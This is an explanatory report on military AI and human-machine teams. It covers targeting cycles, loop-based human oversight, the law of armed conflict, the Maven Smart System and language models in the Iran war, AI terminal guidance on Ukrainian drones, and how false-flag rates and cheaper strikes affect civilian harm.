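# Military AI and human-machine teams: can human oversight reduce the ethical risks?

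## What is military AI, and what does it mean for people and machines to work as a team?

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, for anything from choosing targets to scheduling engine repairs. Computers have helped commanders make decisions since the 1970s, at first by following rules that programmers wrote by hand. Developers now use machine learning, training a system on large amounts of data so that it learns patterns nobody specified. Software can therefore do work that once needed a human analyst, such as recognising a vehicle in a video feed. Most armed forces that use AI say that a human stays in charge, and they often call the arrangement a human-machine team.

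In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that "military AI" covers too many different things to criticise or regulate as a whole. They have a point, since a serious fault in one system may not arise at all in another. Sorting the systems into three groups is enough to start with.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and support uses

A decision-support system gathers data and recommends targets, weapons or plans, while a person formally decides. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) explains that such software can describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, predict events such as enemy troop movements, or recommend an action. Some systems do only one of these. The company Primer, for instance, markets a tool that picks Russian speech out of intercepted audio, translates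 it and summarizes it in bullet points. An error in its output causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once it is activated. People still choose the types of target in advance, and the weapon then finds a particular truck or radar that fits. Such a weapon doesn't have to use AI. Some experts count landmines as autonomous weapons, and missiles that home in on radars by themselves have existed for decades. AI lets autonomous weapons work in more open and changeable places. With an autonomous weapon, a false identification leads straight to an attack unless something prevents it. The definition is still disputed, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of agreement as a critical gap in American policy.

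Everything else falls under support uses. The US Air Force uses a system called PANDA to predict maintenance needs. Airbus has demonstrated autonomous refuelling of several aircraft in flight. The Pentagon built a search tool, GAMECHANGER, to find and compare its own policies, which together are more than 100 times as long as *War and Peace*. These uses attract little ethical debate, mostly with good reason, but Wood and colleagues point out that a maintenance model may learn least about the worst failures, because a crash often destroys the data along with the aircraft. They also warn that a language model that replaces a legal term with a near-synonym could lead someone to act illegally.

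Whether a system is decision support or an autonomous weapon depends on its settings as much as its hardware. The American Patriot air-defence system provides decision support in manual mode, where it selects a target and an operator decides whether to engage it, but acts as an autonomous weapon in "auto-fire" mode, where it engages the target on its own.

### One strike, step by step

Armed forces organise their attacks in a targeting cycle, which runs from finding a possible target, through checking and approving it, to striking it and assessing the result. The cycle differs between countries; the American version, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), has six phases: setting objectives, developing and ranking targets, working out which weapons or other means would suit them, deciding and assigning forces, carrying out the mission, and assessing it. When a target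 turns up too late for the plan, crews and staff run through six quicker steps inside the mission phase: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the "kill chain".

In a hypothetical case, rockets are hitting a city, and a commander orders her forces to destroy the launchers. Her staff specify what counts as a launcher, how certain an identification must be and who may approve a strike. They also keep a no-strike list, which includes a village clinic. Blanchard and Bruun think AI has so far done little to shape goals at this level, although wargaming software may influence them indirectly.

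A surveillance drone searches an orchard for targets, and image-recognition software marks a truck as a probable launcher. An analyst can discard the detection, keep watching or send it on. Other people have already influenced the detection by choosing the software's training images and the score at which it raises an alert.

In the *fix* step, the staff point more sensors at the truck to confirm what it is and exactly where it stands. Software can merge the images, radar returns and phone signals into one estimate. A person can then judge whether that estimate meets the commander's standard for "positive identification". The target's validity depends on that decision, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*.

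*Track.* The truck drives off and stops beside a barn at the edge of the village. Tracking software can follow it and predict how long it will stay exposed. If the sensors lose it behind trees, the staff may have to fix it again, because the next truck to come out may be a different one.

The *target* step can be the longest. The staff check the truck against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the no-strike list. They choose a weapon, estimate the harm to bystanders and ask for approval. Software can suggest the weapon and calculate the expected damage. An officer approves or refuses the request with advice from a military lawyer.

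In the engage step, the order goes to a pilot, who must receive and understand it. The staff keep checking the scene in case a family walks into the yard. An autonomous weapon could replace the pilot and search for the truck on its own.

*Assess.* Software compares pictures from before and after the strike. People decide whether it worked, whom it hurt and whether to strike again.

The steps often overlap, and one armed drone with good sensors can carry out nearly all of them. They may also have to happen within a few minutes. The U.S. Air Force lists harm to non-combatants and attacks on friendly forces among the risks that commanders must weigh when they shorten the process.

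It is hard to identify a single moment when somebody decided to destroy the truck. The officer who approves the strike sees a vehicle that other people and programs have already given a label, a score and a history. She can still refuse, but much of the debate about human oversight is about how much her judgement can add so late in the process.

### In the loop and on the loop

Most discussions of oversight describe decisions as a loop and ask where the person stands in relation to it. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, sets out the usual terms. Suppose the weapon in the hypothetical strike is a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area and then dives onto a target and explodes.

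With a person *in the loop*, the software marks the truck and shows it to an operator, and the munition keeps circling until she approves the attack. With a person *on the loop*, the munition begins the attack by itself, and she has perhaps twenty seconds to call it off. If she does nothing, whether because she is distracted, unsure or cut off, the truck survives in the first case and the munition hits it in the second. If nobody watches or can intervene, for instance because jamming has broken the radio link, the person is *out of the loop* (Bode writes "off the loop").

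Bode uses "autonomous weapon" only for this last arrangement. Blanchard and Bruun also use it for weapons that a person supervises and can override. Their broader definition is more useful, because a weapon with a supervisor on the loop can still attack without anyone's approval.

A serious weakness of the loop terms is that they describe where a person can act, but not whether she can act well. An operator with two seconds and a grainy picture is just as much in the loop as one with an hour and three sensors. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from Britain's defence research laboratory, warn that the loop image oversimplifies a complex set of relationships. This is why there are demands for "meaningful human control", in which a person has the knowledge, time and power to change the outcome. A person also cannot always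 supervise in real time, because communication links fail, an incoming missile may leave too little time, and one operator can watch only so many drones. In those cases people can still exercise control beforehand by limiting where, when and against what the weapon may act.

### Three rules of law

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in war. Three of its rules bear directly on targeting.

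*Distinction* is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians as such. Article 48 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires warring parties to distinguish "at all times" between civilians and combatants, as the ICRC's *Practice Relating to Rule 1* records. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross, which states have charged with protecting people in war.) Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. In the invented strike, the rocket launcher is a lawful target, but a farmer's grain lorry in the same orchard is not, even if they look alike from above.

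*Proportionality* applies once the target is lawful. It bans an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military gain. Suppose the launcher is broken and out of rockets, and thirty civilians are sheltering in the barn next to it. Destroying the launcher would achieve little militarily and probably kill many of them, so the commander must not attack, even though the launcher remains a military object.

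*Precautions* are the feasible steps that an attacker must take to verify targets and spare civilians. The commander might send a second drone to look at the truck from the side, use a smaller warhead, or wait until the truck has left the village. Because only feasible steps are required, she may not have to wait if an hour's delay means another salvo on the city.

Software can help with all three, and some states already use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike. Their commanders treat the estimate as one source among several. The ICRC insists in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* that people must make the legal judgement and remain accountable for it. Calculation alone does not settle proportionality, for example. A program can estimate that a strike would kill four bystanders, but deciding whether four deaths are excessive requires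 weighing them against the military gain, and there is no common unit for comparing the two.

### What "team" adds to "tool"

An officer who measures the distance to the truck with a laser rangefinder is using a tool. She presses a button and reads a number, and neither she nor the device works differently afterwards.

A human-machine team consists of people and AI systems that share a task, each doing part of the sensing, judging or acting. For example, software searches forty video feeds for launchers while an analyst examines whatever it flags. Information passes in both directions, as she labels one truck a launcher and another a grain lorry, and the software searches again using those labels. Over time, the software sends her more of the doubtful cases when the light is poor, and she learns that it confuses launchers with grain lorries and checks those more carefully.

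Military writers often define teaming more loosely. For Boardman and McNeish, it means allocating functions between human and AI agents as the objectives require, which would cover many systems that never adjust to anyone. Drones such as Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which its developers intend as a "wingman", are a more ambitious example. A human pilot would direct several of these aircraft, and each would handle much of its own flying and fighting.

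Britain's Ministry of Defence proposed in 2018 that human-machine teams give people the tasks that people do best and machines the tasks that machines do best. Bode doubts that the work divides so neatly. This division assumes that each side's strengths stay the same when the two work together. But a person who hands a search over to a machine and only checks the results has to watch for rare errors, which people have long been known to do badly.

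Bode therefore prefers to speak of *distributed agency*. Agency here is the capacity to decide and act, and in her account it arises from the interaction between people and machines, so examining either alone will not reveal it. Arrangements range from those that leave most room for human judgement to those that leave most to the machine. If software ranks a hundred vehicles and an analyst has time to look at only the top three, the analyst makes a real choice among those three but has no say over the other ninety-seven. The phrase "human in the loop" does not capture this. Distributed agency also makes it harder to say who should answer for the result, because it places agency between people and machines. Bode accepts this difficulty and still wants people to keep a real capacity to decide.

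The word "team" may also mislead, because a targeting program cannot make promises, refuse orders or take blame as a human teammate can. The ICRC says that the people who use a system must comply with the law, and that the system itself has no such duty. On this view, an AI system is a tool, however elaborate, and calling it a teammate may encourage people to hand over judgements they should make themselves.

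The word "tool" can also mislead. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, object to the common picture of decision-support systems as harmless aids that augment human decisions without influencing them. Both objections seem right. "Team" fairly describes how people and software divide the work, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the software shares responsibility.

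### Three tests of lower ethical risk

Supporters of human-machine teams often say that these teams reduce the ethical risks of war. This claim is too vague to check unless they specify which risks they mean and what they are comparing the teams with. The natural comparison is with people working alone and with machines working alone, and the risks can be assessed with three tests.

The first is whether there are fewer wrongful deaths and unlawful attacks. These overlap but are not the same. An officer who took every feasible precaution but still hit the grain lorry and killed the farmer driving it may have broken no law.

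The second is whether someone can fairly be held responsible for each attack. A person's approval is not enough if they had no time to review the attack or no way to know that the software was wrong.

The third test is whether decisions about killing respect the people affected. The ICRC asks that human judgement remain in any decision that puts life and dignity at risk. Some people think a person is wronged when a machine selects them as a target, even if the selection is correct. Others think the way a target was chosen makes no difference to the person killed. This test is the hardest to measure, and some readers will give it little weight.

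A team can reduce civilian deaths without keeping anyone accountable for them, and the reverse is also possible. For example, software might halve civilian deaths but leave nobody answerable for those that remained. A conscientious officer might take full responsibility for every strike and still kill more bystanders than the software would have.

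## How do armed forces use AI now?

The best-documented military AI in use is the American Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from Palantir. Officers use it to find targets, choose weapons and order strikes from a single screen. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, according to a senior Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Every American combatant command, a top-level military headquarters, already used it in March, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). NATO's own version became fully operational on 22 June 2026, as Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*.

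User counts show who has access to a system, but little about how they use it. Anonymous sources in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) cautioned that the Pentagon had disclosed very little about whether the commands had moved beyond fragmented use.

### From drone video to a targeting platform

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, started Project Maven in April 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, describes analysts who spent sixteen-hour days searching the footage for small anomalies. Cameron Stanley is the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer and once led Project Maven, so he knows the project well but also has a stake in it. Engineers trained image-recognition models on hand-labelled pictures so that the software could alert an analyst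 when something of interest appeared.

Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over soon after. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early use of the technology in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians.

Over the following years the project grew from a video tool into a system for running strikes. The main public explainer is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It distinguishes Maven from the Maven Smart System, which news reports often treat as the same thing. Maven is the whole programme, including the recognition models, while the Maven Smart System is the platform where people see those models' output, along with much else, and act on it.

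Palantir's first contract for the Maven Smart System, in May 2024, was worth up to $480 million over five years, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the system a "program of record" by the end of September, which would give it stable funding in the defence budget. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports experts' worries about the safety of moving so fast.

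### How a detection becomes a strike

Maven first collects data. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected it to 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has risen a lot since. The sources include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Many of the sensors use their own data formats, and before Maven, analysts sometimes had to carry printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the project, recalled that staff spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Those figures are surely an impression rather than a measurement, but nobody seems to dispute the general picture.

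Recognition models then scan the imagery. When part of an image resembles an object they were trained to recognize, such as a missile launcher, the software draws a yellow box around it on screen. Blue boxes mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. A person can confirm or reject each label. Doing the first pass by hand would be impractical. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images.

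A yellow box means only that some pixels look like a launcher. The object might be a decoy, a wreck or a grain lorry. So the system also compares the detection with other kinds of evidence, a process called data fusion. In an example from Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven system plans Iraq-scale operations with a fraction of the staff*, an Iranian mentions on Telegram, a messaging service, that a missile launcher has just passed the house, and satellites have detected emissions from military radios in the same area. Neither clue would justify much alone, but Maven can connect them and propose a target.

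Combining data from several sources helps most when the sources are independent and current. An outdated database entry can seem to confirm a target that no longer exists. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a strike that destroyed a school in the Iranian town of Minab. According to the preliminary military assessment, US intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school.

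Once a user has accepted the launcher as a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other forces that could attack it. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Stanley demonstrated this part in public in March 2026. He turned an object on the map into a detection and moved it into a workflow with what he described as "Left click, right click, left click". From there the user picks a course of action and orders the strike. This work used to take eight or nine separate systems, and people had to move each detection between them.

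After the strike, the software helps assess the damage. Klare writes that it can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

How much of this is automated depends on the customer. In *Special Report*, Palantir representatives gave Rozouvan an example in which the software sends a message straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targets and passed them on with a phone or tablet. A person is still in the loop in both cases, but the pilot mostly has to trust whoever approved the target.

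Exercises in 2023 and 2024 best illustrate the gain in speed. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the over 2,000 staff who handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement, because its design lets people validate AI labels. CSIS gives no error rates to support this, and exercises are a poor source of them because nobody can be killed by mistake.

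The public demonstrations are also weak evidence. One former senior defence official described Stanley's demonstration to DefenseScoop as an "extended Palantir commercial" and thought viewers would wrongly conclude that AI was running the war.

### What language models add

Recognition models find objects in images. Language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, work mainly with text. They answer questions, summarise documents and follow instructions in ordinary language. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and Claude then supplied the language functions in Maven.

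Palantir's documentation describes several tools that use a language model. One lets users analyse documents they upload, another gives assistants access to the organisation's own information, and a third lets people build new functions without writing code. In a 2023 demonstration, an analyst asks an assistant about conditions on a battlefield, receives information and proposed courses of action, and then advances parts of the plan in the same window. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, said that a language model can also process thousands of detections and search for patterns over time, such as trucks that keep returning to one barn at night.

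An anonymous intelligence official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If the two gains multiply, targeting would be fifty times faster. No published test supports the official's estimate.

Accounts of Claude's part in the Iran war differ. The Washington Post reported that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. The Wall Street Journal listed intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles among Claude's uses, according to Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026). But Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude does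 not recommend targets directly, and instead helps to coordinate Maven's other modules and works as a sophisticated interface. Many of those modules are older than any language model.

These accounts may be compatible, since the Post described the combined system and Defense One described one component. Defense One is probably right that Maven could produce targets without Claude. Still, an interface can influence a decision, for instance if it selects which databases to query and omits a caveat from its summary.

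The role of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is even less clear. In June 2026 Stanley said in a court filing that Grok was deployed in Maven for targeting, intelligence, readiness and recruitment. Air Force Times' *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports that he credited Grok with helping US forces use over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in the first four days of the war. He did not explain what Grok did. CSIS, by contrast, named only Anthropic as a supplier of Maven's language models up to the time it wrote, and considered it unclear whether models from any other company would follow.

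Stanley was in a position to know, so his statement deserves some weight. However, he made it to support the government's effort to have a lawsuit dismissed. The lawsuit threatened the power supply of xAI's data centres, so he had a strong reason to stress how much Grok mattered. According to the filing, Maven users process nearly two billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), or about 1.5 billion words, each day on the top-secret network.

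The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic as a supplier after a dispute over the terms of use. According to The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), which carried the Post's report, the military planned to keep using Claude until it had a replacement.

### The numbers from the Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The American part of the campaign was called Operation Epic Fury. Almost every figure for its pace comes from American officials, who have not published the supporting data.

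Pentagon officials announced on 2 March that US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. Central Command (CENTCOM) then reported more than 1,250 in the first 48 hours, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*. By 6 April, CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) listed more than 13,000. Stanley and the White House gave the same total for the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

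Maven may have helped to build and organise the list of targets for the first day, but it did not find 1,000 targets in a day. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the first strikes followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against this set of targets, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. The pace also seems to have dropped steeply after the first day, as one would expect if the forces had begun with a list prepared in advance. The first day therefore seems to be weaker evidence of what AI can do than reports often suggest, although CSIS calls it a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

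The number of "dynamic" targets, which forces find and attack during the operation, better indicates what fast software contributes. *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (Shafaq News, 2026) reports that Caine counted 4,000 of these among the 13,000. That is a little over 100 a day, each of which had to pass through the short find-to-assess sequence. But nobody outside the military can tell how many the software proposed and how many came from a pilot, an intercepted call or an ally.

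Stanley told Congress that AI had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and, separately, that the time needed to synchronise targeting across the region had fallen from weeks to hours. The first claim presumably refers to a single computing step, since no staff could check a target against the law and the no-strike list in seconds. He did not say how long a person spent on each target or how often the software was wrong, the two figures that would matter most for judging human oversight.

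### Ukrainian drones and the last stretch of flight

In Ukraine, the most widely discussed use of AI is on the weapon itself. Both sides rely on small attack drones that a pilot flies by watching live video from the drone's camera. Stanley told Congress that Ukraine now makes millions of drones a year and that many cost less than $1,000. The drones' weak point is the radio link that carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone.

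A jammer drowns out that link with noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so a jammer on the target gains a large advantage as the drone approaches. Suppose the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and the jammer is 100 metres from it. If both transmitters are equally powerful and nothing blocks either signal, the jammer's signal is 10,000 times stronger when it reaches the drone. The drone is also flying low near the target, so hills and trees may block the pilot's signal altogether. Pilots therefore tend to lose control when they need it most, in the last few seconds of the flight.

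Terminal guidance lets a drone reach its target after losing the link to its pilot. While the link still works, the pilot marks a target on the screen. A small computer on the drone stores what the target looks like, finds the same pattern in each new video frame and steers towards it. The drone then needs neither the pilot nor satellite navigation. In October 2024 Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports defence technology, told Reuters that most units hit their targets with 30 to 50 percent of manually piloted drones, and new pilots with as few as 10 percent. He predicted about 80 percent for drones with AI guidance. He was promoting the technology, but a large improvement is plausible because these drones can keep steering after the link fails.

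When a drone's last stretch of flight is automated, a person still chooses the target, so the drone resembles a guided missile more than an autonomous weapon. However, nobody can call off the attack once jamming has cut the link. Some units instead use drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, so the pilot can steer until impact. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag. Jamming therefore gives armies a strong reason to automate the last stretch of flight, but it is not their only option.

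Following a target that a pilot has marked is much easier than recognising one, though a tracker can still fail when smoke or trees hide the vehicle, or switch to a similar one parked beside it. Recognition software must determine what an object is and whose it is. Both armies drive Soviet-designed tanks and armoured vehicles, so a correct label of "tank" does not identify the enemy. Telling people apart is harder still, because a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender, and so protected by law, can look much like one who is fighting. A processor cheap enough for a disposable drone is poorly suited to detecting that difference in a shaky, low-resolution image.

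### American and British plans

The US government has decided to expand military AI quickly. On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, issued a new AI strategy directing the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists the strategy's main elements as seven "pace-setting projects", demands for access to data across the department, and more computing power.

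Stanley described several of the projects to Congress. Swarm Forge develops groups of semi-autonomous drones. Ender's Foundry is a simulator for improving how people and machines fight together. Others would get intelligence to combat units faster or give staff access to commercial language models and AI agents, which can carry out many steps of a task by themselves.

*The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney's paper for military programme managers, highlights the strategy's rule of "30-day AI Model Parity", under which the department should be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. This rule affects oversight directly, because an officer who has just learned which mistakes one model tends to make may then have to start again with its successor. Defense One (2026) observed that the six-page strategy does not mention the ethical use of AI and treats the idea of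 AI responsibility with suspicion. The omission does not repeal existing rules, but commanders and suppliers can see from it what their leaders want first.

Britain is also trying to shorten the time between detection and attack. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised a "Digital Targeting Web" by 2027, which would connect sensors and weapons across the army, navy and air force. A ship could detect a threat and an aircraft or drone could attack it. The government said it would invest more than £1 billion, and in September 2025 it announced a partnership with Palantir on software for military decisions and targeting.

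Neither plan specifies how much a person will do. Palantir's head of UK defence, Polly Scully, told Rozouvan that a human stays in the loop, and that the system can adapt, within legal bounds, to how far a military "wants to automate targeting". *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties, and criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, Britain could not show whether faster targeting had reduced or increased civilian deaths.

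### Israel, Russia and China

Israel has used AI to propose targets on a large scale, including with Gospel and Lavender in Gaza. Its strike rates also help to check claims about Maven. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, notes that the Israeli military announced hitting 1,600 Hezbollah targets in Lebanon in 24 hours in September 2024. That is more than the American total for the first day in Iran. Such a campaign is easier for Israel because Lebanon is on its border, but the comparison shows that a military can hit more than a thousand targets in a day without Maven.

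Much of the public evidence about Russia's use of military AI comes from its enemy, Ukraine. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Ukraine can examine wreckage, so its account of the drone's components is probably sound. It can learn much less from wreckage about how often Russian units let the drone choose targets, or how well the drone chooses them.

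China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and its armed forces have sought AI for drones, command and intelligence. Outside researchers rely heavily on procurement notices, technical journals and parade displays, which show what the military wants and what it wishes others to see. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no combat record to test this evidence against.

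### Uses that do not involve attacks

Most people who use AI in the American military never select a target. Stanley reported in May 2026 that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models, had 1.2 million users and had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents. People use the agents to search legislation and for many other office tasks. Maven has also spread into such work. An official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. It also helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies. Stanley now wants to connect Maven to supply chains so that planners can prepare for wars lasting months. The risks of these uses are mostly different from those of targeting. A wrong forecast could leave a field hospital without blood, and an error about which intelligence can be shared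 could expose a source. But some uses can also affect lethal decisions. Stanley's examples of what the agents do include "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict", and a soldier who gets a wrong answer may act on it in combat.

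## What ethical risks does military AI create?

Military AI can make mistakes about who is a fighter, and soldiers who stop making hard decisions may forget how. Improving the software reduces only some of the ethical risks. Better recognition models might reduce the number of bystanders killed by mistake in each strike, but also make strikes so easy to prepare that commanders order many more. Some critics would object to a machine selecting people to kill even if it never made an error.

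### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a system screens 100,000 people in a city, of whom 2,000 are fighters and the rest are civilians. (All the numbers here are invented.) The system flags 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 percent of the civilians. It therefore flags 1,800 fighters and 4,900 civilians, so about 73 percent of its flags are wrong.

The same system looks excellent by a more common measure, overall accuracy. It classifies 94,900 of the 100,000 people correctly, so its maker could fairly advertise it as 95 percent accurate. Nearly all of those 94,900 people are civilians it did not flag.

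Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that autonomous weapons will eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, object that some of his evidence comes from companies' marketing. One firm claimed 94.78 percent accuracy in recognising objects, and another claimed nearly 95 percent certainty for a scanner that finds concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure is enough to work out how many people would be wrongly flagged as fighters in a city at war, because that also depends on how rare fighters are.

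With the error rates held fixed, the invented system gives these results:

| Fighters among 100,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 4,990 | 97% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 4,900 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 33% |
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 5% |

Wrong flags outnumber right ones whenever fighters make up less than about 5.3 percent of the population. Engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent, without missing any more fighters, to reduce the share of flags that are wrong to 10 percent in the original city.

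This is probably part of why the setting matters so much. In a later article, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) expects machines to outperform people fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities. Heyns (2017), a human rights lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, points out that many current wars are fought this way, and that fighters there often wear no uniform and can be recognised only by what they do.

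The military does not necessarily strike everyone the system flags. If an analyst checks all 6,700 flagged people against fresh evidence, with the same error rates as the system, she will keep 1,620 fighters and 245 civilians on the list. The share of civilians falls from 73 percent to 13 percent. But if she looks at the same phone records that misled the software, she may well make the same mistakes, and her approval would then add very little.

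The other reply is that the same arithmetic applies to people, who often see less clearly and have less time. A study cited in a footnote to *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023), itself strongly critical of autonomous weapons, found that human misidentification caused close to half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. Heller therefore argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can show that the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers would. That seems the right test for this risk, but it is demanding because it requires error rates for both weapons and soldiers. The legal scholar Marta Bo has objected that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Heller calls this a legitimate concern, but thinks that psychological experiments and records of soldiers' shooting accuracy partly fill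 the gap.

### How correct software repeats an old error

An algorithm can work exactly as its designers intended and still send a missile to the wrong building if its data is out of date. Out-of-date maps appear to have led to the strike on the school in Minab. Armed forces were attacking buildings based on old maps long before they had AI.

Targeting software can spread one bad record further than manual filing did. Suppose an analyst correctly marks a compound as a weapons depot, and three years later the fighters leave and two families move in. When staff had to pull files by hand, the outdated entry might have gone unread. Software can retrieve it in every search of the district, rank it, and show it to a dozen planners in a week. Because those planners share a database, they all make the same mistake and are less likely to catch it than if they worked from separate notes and made different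 ones.

Bias in training data is harder to notice. Renic and Schwarz recount that in Vietnam, where American commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead, troops often treated anyone in a conical hat or loose dark clothes as a potential enemy. A classifier trained on those troops' reports would have learned that such clothes indicate an enemy, because they did in the reports. It would have passed its tests, since the test cases would have carried the same labels. To discover the problem, engineers would have needed an independent way to find out who the dead were.

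Schwarz and Renic add that developers often build and test autonomous systems on small samples, and sometimes on synthetic or unsuitable data. Even slight differences between the training data and the battlefield can then change what a weapon does.

Heller responds that soldiers have these problems too. They have prejudices, and no training can cover every situation they will meet. Machines can practise on far more situations because they don't need to eat or sleep. Training also can't realistically recreate the fear of death, which is a major cause of bad decisions in combat. Heller also notes that researchers have reduced bias in several civilian AI systems. He might have added that a correction to a shared database reaches every user at once, while retraining an army takes years.

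This is a good answer once somebody has found an error, but it helps much less when an army rarely investigates whom it has killed, because that army will find few of its errors.

### Cheaper strikes and total harm

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an air force carries out 100 strikes in a month and kills one civilian for every two strikes, so 50 civilians die. New software improves identification and halves the rate to one civilian for every four strikes. It also saves so much staff work that the air force now carries out 400 strikes a month. As a result, 100 civilians die in a month, twice as many as before, even though each strike kills half as many on average.

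Total harm is the number of strikes multiplied by the average harm per strike. If software halves the average harm but the number of strikes more than doubles, total harm rises. Economists call a similar pattern the rebound effect. More efficient engines make driving cheaper, so people drive more, though usually not enough to cancel the fuel savings. In war, whether strikes increase enough to raise total harm depends on what was limiting them. Faster staff work changes little if the limit was missiles or aircraft, but it could change a great deal if the limit was the time people needed to prepare targets, as the staff savings during the Maven exercises suggest.

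The additional targets are also likely to be less important and less well documented, because staff usually start with the most important and best-documented ones and move down the list when they have spare capacity. Fighters are presumably rarer among these people, so a larger share of the flags will be wrong.

Officials first justified the American drone campaign against terrorism as a response to confirmed terrorists at the highest level, but Renic and Schwarz describe how standards slipped as the killing became routine. Barack Obama later said that the machinery "started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms. People chose those targets, so the campaign is evidence about the effects of making strikes easier more than about AI.

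The law of targeting does not address the problem. Commanders must judge the proportionality of each attack separately, as Heyns explains, so if 400 attacks each pass the test, all are lawful, however much harm they cause in total. Human review may not slow the attacks much either. Schwarz and Renic quote a report that officers using Maven could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes, could weaken that review further.

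In evidence to a British parliamentary committee, *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Enemark warns that AI might increase the overall amount of political violence in the world even if it reduced unjust harm in each incident. His main concern is escalation, because attack and defence could become too fast for people to follow. Language models may add to this danger.

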